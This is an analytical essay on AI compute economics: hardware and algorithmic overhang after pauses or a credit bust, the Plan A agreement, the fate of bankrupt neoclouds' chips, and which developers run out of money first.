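The overhang argument depends on chips continuing to arrive. During a short pause they almost certainly would, because builders have already ordered them and arranged the money. Anthropic's postponement of a training run, for example, is too short and too narrow to affect construction. It also does little to slow progress. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, postponing the run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

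A long deliberate pause, by contrast, could easily cause a credit-induced slowdown of its own, which would shrink the overhang. Suppose a developer that used half its compute to serve customers must now use all of it for them, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest design, and its total compute quadruples over the next year. It would have to sell eight times as much computing as before, with models that are hardly any better. It might find the buyers, since demand for existing models is growing, but prices would probably fall. Lenders would then hesitate to finance the next round of data centers, as banks in Asia did in 2026 over new chip rules.

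Governments might try to prevent that. Many people who want the ability to slow AI research also want more data centers. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States prepare with China to manage the risks of rapid capability growth, and that Congress ensure companies can build data centers in America. Building more data centers lets customers keep benefiting from existing AI, but it also adds compute that could be used when progress restarts.

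Some rules would even encourage construction. If a developer may use only a fixed percentage of its compute for capability research, it can do more of that research by acquiring more compute. Gan notes this possibility but leaves it out of the model.

### The dispute over overhang since 2023

Hardware overhang became a standard objection in the 2023 debate over pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published that December, explained it with a thought experiment in which governments everywhere ban progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips have improved in the meantime, so developers can immediately train much larger models, and capability rises rapidly toward its old trend. Safety researchers get less time with the most advanced models than they would have had under steady progress, and the public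 gets less time to adjust.

AI Impacts then searched other technologies for similar cases, in which an outside event interrupted a clear trend, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. It went through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and its own 21 case studies of sudden progress.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a record-breaking car used one, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, though they never quite returned to the earlier trend. Optical cables showed a clearer pattern of pause and catch-up, but the pause came from technical difficulties with the cables themselves. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it,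 so there is no sign that the cost of making it fell suddenly.

AI Impacts offered several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the talent returns more slowly than the investment. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the input. Makers of record-breaking cars bought a negligible share of the world's jet engines, but AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on AI progress would probably slow progress in chips too.

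A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, others proposed a new example, warships. Treaties had limited their construction between the world wars. Tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not for the other great powers.

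The search of historical cases is a good reason not to treat overhang as inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about the pauses people propose now. In the 2023 thought experiment, all progress in AI capabilities stopped, which would have removed a major reason to buy better chips. A pause that shifts compute to serving customers preserves much more of that demand.

### Ways to deal with the accumulated compute

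The argument has returned in the debate over Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Growing compute would weaken the agreement in the meantime because a country that cheated could reach the frontier faster.

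A five-year pause could create a large compute overhang. If compute doubled every six months throughout, it would grow about a thousandfold, and with Gan's elasticity research would restart 32 times as fast. Compute is very unlikely to grow that quickly for five years. If it doubled every 24 months instead, it would grow less than sixfold and research would restart about 2.4 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolved. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the harm depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If AI was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster takeoff could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, the accumulated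 chips could make one possible and raise the risk dramatically. Unused compute is therefore a bigger worry for people who are fairly optimistic about AI on its present course.

Governments could respond by controlling chips as well as research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and keep them in data centers that both sides can audit. According to the post, the supply is easy to control because only a few companies can design AI chips. Such controls would let governments limit the overhang directly, but would mean giving up some of the services that new chips could provide.

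Plan A also provides for destroying compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the new data centers could be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If it worked, this would remove the overhang just when it became dangerous. But each government would have to give its rival the power to destroy an extremely expensive asset.

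A developer could also use the extra compute for safety. In one of Gan's policies, the developer spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then repeats the original development path, using one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent in the full-speed scenario to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as that scenario assumes. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so it's hard to see who would finance this without government support.

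That result depends only partly on the extra chips. If compute didn't grow, repeating the path would take half of it, leaving half for safety instead of seven eighths. Because Gan assumes diminishing returns, safety knowledge would then accumulate only about 20 percent more slowly during the development phase. The main version of the model also makes safety progress depend on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. If large safety experiments turn out to be essential, a shortage of chips would do more damage.

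The most practical response may be to limit research compute once progress resumes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for internal research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. It recommends this over a ban on new data centers or a six-month halt to training runs. A fixed cap limits research compute to the same amount no matter how many chips the company installs.

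A percentage cap becomes less restrictive as compute grows. Suppose a developer has to cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 15 percent, the level Larsen and Dean propose. Once its total compute has grown 3.3-fold, it has as much compute for that research as before the cap. That takes about 10 months if compute doubles every six months, and about three and a half years if it doubles every 24. A government that chose a percentage cap would have to keep lowering it while capital was plentiful, but less often if credit was tight.

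## What becomes of idle data centers and chips after a bust

If the owner of a running AI data center goes bankrupt, the chips will probably keep running. The money for the chips is already spent, so renting them out is worthwhile as long as the rent covers electricity, upkeep and the building. A bust would mostly change who owns finished data centers and what they charge, and the capacity lost would be in sites that are never finished.

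Idle compute weakens a credit-induced slowdown, because developers that still have money could rent or buy it for less. But their savings would be smaller than the fall in hardware prices, because chips age quickly and cost a lot to run, and a frontier training run needs many modern chips wired closely together.

### Who has a claim on what

A single data center can have several owners, each with its own lenders. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes sites where one borrower finances the campus and another finances the chips inside it. Typically, a property developer owns and has mortgaged the land, the grid connection and the building. A neocloud rents space there and fills it with chips, which it has pledged to other lenders. It repays those lenders with its customers' payments.

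Lenders try to keep the chips and the customer contracts together. According to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, a CoreWeave loan of August 2023 was the first to put both into a separate company designed to survive its parent's bankruptcy. If CoreWeave failed, those lenders could look for another operator and keep collecting the customers' payments. They would have to act quickly, because Clifford Chance points out that customers may be entitled to stop paying when the service gets worse.

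Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, written by a law firm that litigates such disputes, explains what American lenders can do after a default. The table combines its account with the likely outcomes:

| Asset | Who usually has the claim | What can happen after a default |
|---|---|---|
| Land, grid connection and building | Mortgage lenders | A court-appointed receiver runs the site until the lenders foreclose and sell it |
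| Chips and servers | The neocloud's lenders | The lenders seize them, then sell them or lease them where they stand |
| Customer contracts | Usually the same lenders | Customers keep paying if somebody keeps the service running |
| Unfinished site | Construction lenders | A new owner finishes it, or it stands empty |

Disputes can delay a sale. The borrower may argue that the lender undervalued the chips or sold them carelessly, and a bankruptcy trustee may challenge the transfer of assets to the separate company. If new chips lose a third of their value in a year, each month in court lowers their value by about 3 percent. Many loans have cross-default clauses, so one missed payment can put all of a company's loans into default. A large neocloud's failure could therefore put a lot of hardware on the market at once.

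Nvidia has agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave can't sell through 2032, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). Minevich also cites an estimate that CoreWeave has a nearly 63 percent chance of defaulting within five years.

Unfinished sites have less protection. Google has guaranteed the rent that the neocloud Fluidstack will owe on a data center in upstate New York, but the guarantee takes effect only once the building is complete and the lease has started. If construction runs more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can withdraw and Google owes nothing. Clifford Chance reports that lenders, particularly in Western Europe, now even finance land that has power but no tenant. In a bust, such sites could stay empty until investors return.

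### What lasts and what ages

The grid connection may be the most valuable part of a failed project, since Quinn Emanuel reports that getting a new one can take up to five years. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley 2026), an investment commentary, predicts that lenders will recover most of their money from powered sites and that the surplus will be in chips. The building also lasts, but its cooling and wiring suit AI chips, so converting it to ordinary cloud computing is expensive. A new owner installing newer AI chips can reuse much more of it.

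Estimates of how long the chips last vary. Quinn Emanuel notes that CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years in its accounts, while project lawyers and engineers usually assume three to four years and some analysts only two or three. Microsoft rented out one older Nvidia model for about seven and a half years, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). These figures may differ because a chip can become uncompetitive for frontier training long before it stops earning money on less demanding work.

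Barkr, which sells collateral valuations to lenders, estimates that chips lose 30 to 40 percent of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years. In April 2026 it valued a used H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, at $25,000 to $30,000, down from more than $40,000 at the peak of the shortage in late 2023, and the older A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) gives lower prices for the A100 version with less memory, at about $7,800 refurbished, and cites a report of used cards selling for $2,000 to $4,000. These are mostly asking prices, and a forced sale of thousands of chips could bring in much less per chip.

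Rents for AI chips have both fallen and risen. IntuitionLabs, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the short-term rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that fast-rising demand pushed the rent on one-year H100 contracts up 40 percent from its low in October 2025, although most observers had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper as newer ones arrived.

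By November 2026 there were signs of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reported that the rent for an H200, an H100 with more memory, had fallen 16 percent in under two weeks to $6.53 an hour. That was still 43 percent more than the $4.56 that *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in early September. Both figures come from the trading platform Ornn.

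Old chips kept their value in 2026 because compute was scarce, so their prices that year are poor evidence of what they would be worth in a bust. The fall in H100 rents after 2023 is a better guide. Rents more than halved because supply caught up, even though demand for AI was still growing. If demand also fell, rents could drop further.

### The fiber glut after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable because they assumed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Traffic was only doubling each year, as Transformer recounts, and several of the companies went bankrupt. Feeley gives the example of Global Crossing, which said its network had cost more than $15 billion. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized business for $250 million. That price valued the whole company, including its remaining $200 million of debt and preferred stock,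 at about $600 million, or 4 percent of the network's stated cost. The cables carried traffic for years afterward.

Much of the cost of fiber was in digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades and make it cheap to replace the cable inside. The nearest equivalents in an AI data center are the grid connection and the building, but chips are a large part of the cost and lose much of their value within a few years. Someone who buys chips from a bankrupt company therefore has to use them soon, and can't wait ten years for demand to catch up as a buyer of fiber could.

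### What a 70 percent discount does to the cost of compute

Suppose a neocloud buys a cluster of 10,000 chips for $500 million, or $50,000 per chip including servers and networking. It expects to use them for five years, 7,446 hours a year (85 percent of the time), and needs a 10 percent annual return on its capital. Electricity, the building and staff cost another $0.80 per chip for each hour of use. To cover these costs and earn that return, it has to bring in $2.57 per chip for each hour of use.

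These inputs are assumptions, but the result is realistic. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives an example of an Nvidia rent guarantee that averages $2.36 an hour over six years. At that rent, a neocloud with recent chips would cover its debt payments and earn roughly nothing.

After two years the neocloud defaults, and its lenders sell the cluster for $150 million, or 30 percent of the original price. The buyer has three years of use left:

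| Owner | Price per chip | Years of use | Hardware cost per hour | Running cost per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | $50,000 | 5 | $1.77 | $0.80 | $2.57 |
| Buyer at 30%, chips two years old | $15,000 | 3 | $0.81 | $0.80 | $1.61 |
| Buyer at 30%, chips unused | $15,000 | 5 | $0.53 | $0.80 | $1.33 |

A 70 percent discount on two-year-old chips reduces the cost of an hour of use by only 37 percent, because the running cost stays the same and the buyer must spread the price over fewer years. Even if the chips were free, an hour would cost $0.80.

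A newer chip may still be the better buy. Barkr cites benchmarks in which Nvidia's B200 trains a large model about twice as fast as the H100, the generation before it. If a new chip costs $2.57 an hour and works twice as fast as a used one, it does an hour of the used chip's work for $1.29, compared with $1.61 on the used chip. A training run that needs 240 million hours on the older chips (100,000 of them for 100 days) would cost $617 million at the first owner's hourly cost, $386 million on the discounted chips and $308 million on new ones. The new chips would have to cost more than about $68,000 each for the used ones to be cheaper. Renters seem to account for the difference in speed, since Ornn's rent for a B200 in early September was about twice that for an H100.

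The lenders would probably lose money. Nishball and colleagues report that loans usually cover 70 to 80 percent of the hardware's value. If the neocloud had borrowed $375 million and repaid two fifths, it would still owe $225 million, and the sale would leave its lenders $75 million short. 9fin, a debt-market news service, explains that lenders want borrowers to repay GPU loans in full over their term because they are unsure what the chips will be worth at the end.

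Selling the cluster doesn't by itself reduce what a developer pays to rent it. A new owner who bought it at a discount can still charge the market rent and keep the difference. Rents fall when the supply of chips exceeds demand, which can happen without any defaults.

### Nesov's oversupply argument

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, argues that a slowdown would hurt cloud companies far more than AI developers. Developers can quickly cut what they spend on training and research. Cloud companies have spent much more on capacity for serving customers, which takes years to pay for itself. If demand falls short, they will have too many chips and have to rent them out for less. Developers would lose revenue but also pay less for compute, so the net effect on them might be neutral. Nesov thinks losing the backing of technology giants is a greater risk to developers.

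Long contracts weaken this argument. Most cloud capacity that neoclouds finance with debt is rented out for about five years, according to Nishball and colleagues, and the customer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. If the market rent fell to $2 an hour, a developer that had signed at $4 would still owe $4, while a competitor with cash and few commitments would pay $2. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of compute commitments could become a burden in the same situation where Nesov expects developers to benefit.

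Some contracts are shorter. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that in November Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the current market rent. Nesov had expected xAI to suffer less than the cloud companies because it didn't rent out compute, but its owner, SpaceX, has since become a major supplier of rented compute to other AI developers.

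The chips that become cheap may also be unsuitable for a frontier training run. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so slow connections slow all of them down. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that SpaceX wanted to link Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis, to two other sites more than 10 miles away to train its Grok models, but ran into delays in the connections, an aging network and a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. A buyer combining clusters from several bankrupt neoclouds would face similar difficulties, probably over longer distances.

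Prices in late November followed the same pattern. SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said groups of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying that large clusters are in demand. The discount on the 50,000 H200s suggests that size alone doesn't keep an older cluster's rent from falling.

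Still, a developer can benefit from chips that are useless for its biggest runs. It can serve customers and run small experiments on cheap older chips, and use its best cluster for training. Anthropic was willing to pay $15 billion a year for a site that SpaceX couldn't use as it wanted. Most of a developer's work doesn't need the best cluster, because final training runs take only a small share of its compute. Nesov is probably right that oversupply would make most of a developer's compute cheaper, provided its contracts let it benefit from lower prices. The cost of the largest training runs would fall by less.

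### Who would buy the hardware

Hyperscalers would probably want the powered sites more than the chips. Feeley expects hyperscalers, state-backed investors and other companies with good credit to buy sites for a fraction of what they cost to build. This would lower the cost of later frontier runs, because a hyperscaler could install new chips without waiting years for power. But it might also build less elsewhere, and with fewer competitors it could keep part of the saving.

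When surviving AI developers buy a cluster, their next training run costs less because they get the chips at the sale price and don't have to pay a landlord's profit. The benefit is greatest for recent clusters that are already connected, but other bidders will also pay the most for those.

Governments that buy chips after a bust could raise or lower AI developers' computing costs, depending on who gets to use the chips. The European Union plans AI "gigafactories", about a third funded by EU agencies, according to Clifford Chance, and a bust would let it buy equipment more cheaply. If a government reserved a cluster for hospitals and universities, commercial developers would have slightly fewer chips to rent and would pay slightly more. Leasing the cluster to a national AI company would lower that company's costs.

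**Foreign buyers** who moved chips abroad would raise costs for American developers and lower them for their competitors. US export controls limit such sales and complicate lending. 9fin reports that bankers in Asia struggled to structure a $3 billion to $4 billion loan for chips in Indonesia because some users were Chinese companies that cannot legally buy certain chips. Having fewer eligible buyers also lowers the price of chips in a forced sale. Controls on remote use can also help American developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects that limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI.

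Companies that run services for customers are a natural market for older chips. Nishball and colleagues found that specialist firms serving finished models refuse to sign contracts for more than a year, which suits a lender that wants income from seized chips until it can sell them. If these firms use the older chips for work that newer chips were doing, the next frontier training run gets cheaper. If they only add new services, they compete for the same chips and make that run slightly more expensive.

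Remote training sites may be less suitable for this work. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that they are too far from users to respond quickly. A reader replied that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer. Distance is therefore a minor problem for most chatbot use.

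**Academic and safety researchers** would gain the most relative to their budgets. Barkr notes that academic institutions already buy A100s. At the prices in the example, a safety institute could buy 1,000 two-year-old chips for $15 million and run them for about $6 million a year. The purchase would barely affect a frontier developer's costs, since it is 1 percent of the chips in the 100,000-chip training run above. The institute could study openly available models in depth, but it would still need a developer's cooperation to study the most capable ones.

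## Whether algorithms keep improving when money is short

A developer that gets no new chips can still improve its models by finding better ways to train and run them. These improvements, called algorithmic progress, let it reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the developer can save half its compute or train a model that would previously have needed twice as much.

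When money is short, researchers have more reason to look for efficient methods but fewer chips to test them on. If they find methods that developers can't yet apply at full scale, those methods accumulate as an algorithmic overhang, which developers can use when capital returns. The overhang is smaller if a lack of experiments slows the search.

### How fast methods improve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and that compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 5. These gains multiply, so better methods may matter about as much as extra compute.

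Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of 3 per year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

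If algorithms improved tenfold each year, they would have improved almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests two explanations: training data got much better, and some methods give a bigger advantage to developers with more compute.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test of the first explanation. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Researchers can test ways of filtering text in small training runs, so this work could continue when money is short. But developers also spend billions of dollars on data and on simulated tasks for models to practice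 on, and a company short of cash might cut that spending.

The largest models in this test used at most a millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

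A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data raised efficiency by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Everything else they included adds only a factor of 2.6. The result depends on extrapolating from experiments that used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute to which they apply it.

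*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. On a small version of GPT-2, a combination of three methods that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Methods that need scale can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers who already have enough compute to use them. One of these methods, which reduces the memory a model needs, did not improve training on the small model, although several large models use it.

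Barnett (2025) concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This seems to conflict with the view of Gundlach and colleagues, who think such limits may slow it substantially. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each one. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

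The Transformer helps reconcile the two. Barnett estimates that its inventors used eight chips, far older and slower than H100s, and stayed well below both limits. Finding the idea took little compute, and most of its value came later, as developers trained bigger models. An algorithmic overhang could consist of ideas like this one.

The rule for dividing compute is a less encouraging example for researchers without chips. An earlier version, published in 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. If nobody had been able to afford larger experiments, the mistake might have lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

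Barnett's count also understates the compute needed to invent new algorithms, because it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer and leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. These studies mostly cover the first stage of training. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which models improve by attempting tasks, and there is far less public evidence on how its methods depend on compute.

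### What a developer can cut

OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests that a shortage of money would limit experiments. Final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute budget. The rest, which includes experiments, made up two thirds of the company's total compute spending, which also covered serving customers. These figures come partly from documents shown to investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

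Canceling every final run would therefore have saved OpenAI little. A developer that has to cut its research compute budget by a third must also cut the work that produces better methods, though one facing a milder shortage may not have to.

Experiments are also getting more expensive. Barnett finds that the compute behind a typical innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation will require 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2028. At $4 an hour for an H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed, that would cost about $4.5 million. A large developer could afford this even in a bad year, but it also has to pay for the ideas that don't work.

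### What developers short of chips achieved

Telecomlive's op-ed *A bursting bubble would be great for AI* takes an optimistic view of scarcity, arguing that companies will learn to do more with fewer chips once funding dries up. DT Next's version, *Course correction*, compares this with farming in the early 20th century, when plentiful cheap labor gave farmers little reason to mechanize.

Chinese developers provide the best real-world test, because US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research then shifted, relative to American research, toward compressing models, running them more cheaply and adapting them with less compute. The timing fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it doesn't prove that the controls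 caused the shift. Much of this work also does more to make existing models cheaper to use than to make the next one stronger.

DeepSeek's results are more striking. According to Josephson, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The DeepSeek figure leaves out experiments, which may have used several times as much chip time. Josephson also notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so the company was short of chips only compared with its American competitors.

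DeepSeek's next major model, V4, appeared in April 2026. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a very long input, the larger version needs only 27 percent as much computation per word fragment as its predecessor. The same chips could therefore process up to 3.7 times as much text. But Trivium China (2026) judged that V4 clearly lagged behind the leading American models. DeepSeek also admitted that it didn't have enough chips to offer the larger version to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

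Scarcity seems to have made DeepSeek more efficient, although US officials say it trained V4 on smuggled chips, and American developers accuse it of training on their models' output. Even if these claims are false, the case is an imperfect guide to a bust, because DeepSeek could learn from richer developers that were still running large experiments. In a worldwide shortage of capital, those developers would run fewer experiments.

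### When the researchers run on chips

Human researchers can keep thinking when chips are scarce, but AI systems that do research need chips to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. As it grows, compute replaces salaries as the main limit on research. A developer that gives up rented chips then loses AI researchers as well as the ability to run experiments.

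On the other hand, better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the supply of research labor *L* as

*L* = *H* + *AK*/*c*

where *H* is human labor, *A* is the quality of algorithms, *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers and *c* is the compute that one of them needs at the starting quality. If *A* doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles without a single new chip. Algorithms then improve at the rate

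d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *R*(*E*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

where *R* is the research effort that results from combining experimental compute *E* with labor *L*. As in the time-horizon model, a positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the return to extra effort.

If no new chips arrive, progress depends on whether labor can replace experiments. If it can't, the fixed supply of experiments limits *R*, and progress fades as ideas get harder to find. If it can, for example because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, progress accelerates on the existing chips whenever λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for λ/β. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

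Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case is realistic, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily developers replace labor with compute as compute gets relatively cheaper. A value above 1 means each can largely replace the other. The basic version of their model gave 2.58, while a second version, which counts only experiments close in size to the largest models, gave about zero.

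Neither result is reliable. The team had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second version is about how many large experiments a developer can run, but under this assumption that number never changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) found no data on how much developers spend running AI researchers.

### Which slowdown leaves more unused methods

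A ban on large training runs, such as the one the 2023 open letter asked for, still allows small-scale research. In OpenAI's case, it could have left up to 90 percent of research compute available for finding better methods. A cap on research compute also limits small-scale experiments. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, again assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so cutting its share of total compute from 50 to 15 percent slows it to 55 percent of its previous pace.

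The cap would also have to cover AI systems that do research. Their work is inference, like answering a customer's question, so a rule that limits only training would miss it. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but regulators would also need to know what the inference is for. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data center operators on ways to pause particular research workloads.

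The table compares several year-long slowdowns. It assumes that without a slowdown, methods would become three times as efficient and compute would quadruple, and that algorithmic progress responds to compute as capability research does in Gan's model. The last column multiplies the unused gain from methods by the growth in compute to show how much more a developer could put into its first large run after the slowdown.

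| What stops for a year | Gain from better methods | Growth in compute | Jump at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 3 times | 4 times | 12 times |
| Large training runs, with research compute cut from 50 to 15 percent | 1.8 times | 4 times | 7.3 times |
| All capability research | almost none | 4 times | 4 times |
| New chips, and developers postpone large runs | 2.2 times | none | 2.2 times |
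| New chips, but developers keep training | 2.2 times | none | none |

A ban on large training runs alone leaves the largest algorithmic overhang, and the chips that accumulate during the ban greatly increase the jump in capability when it ends. If the ban allows runs as large as today's biggest, developers can use better methods immediately, so fewer unused improvements build up. But capability then keeps rising during the ban, and after two years a run at the limit would achieve what took nine times as much compute at the start.

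In a slowdown caused by tight credit, developers are still free to apply better methods to the chips they have. An overhang of unused methods therefore builds up mainly if they keep paying for experiments but postpone the large runs that would use the results. That overhang could be larger than after a pause that also caps research compute (2.2 times versus 1.8 in the table), and it could gain value as new chips arrive if it includes ideas that work best at scale. If a bust forced deep cuts in experiments, the overhang would be smaller, unless AI researchers could make up for the missing experiments.

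## Which developers slow first, and who catches up

A shortage of capital slows AI companies roughly in order of how much they depend on outside funding. Neoclouds and heavily indebted builders slow first, then frontier developers that spend more than they earn, then hyperscalers, and finally projects that a government will pay for regardless of profit.

Lenders don't care how cautious a developer is, so a credit crunch may slow careful developers before or after the others. Voluntary restraint is worse in this respect, because the most cautious developers stop first. A coordinated pause is meant to stop everyone at once, but each side must be able to check that the others have stopped.

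A bust centered on the United States would probably shrink the American lead over China. But the lead would shrink less than a comparison of funding suggests, because Chinese developers seem to owe much of their progress to American research.

### Who runs out of money first

Lenders now want to know whether a borrower could repay them even if the price of compute fell, according to Feeley. Most neoclouds fail that test. Feeley reports that Elon Musk thinks debt markets have almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk's company SpaceX, which earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet, borrowed $40 billion for chips.

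Rike and Buchanan (2026) explain in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that neoclouds with creditworthy tenants can still borrow at about half the rate that others pay. Projects without a signed customer are therefore likely to stop first. But even a signed customer may not be enough. Schmedders (2026) notes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Microsoft alone accounted for two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

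OpenAI comes next. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Even the full $20 billion would cover only half the cash it expects to use in 2027.

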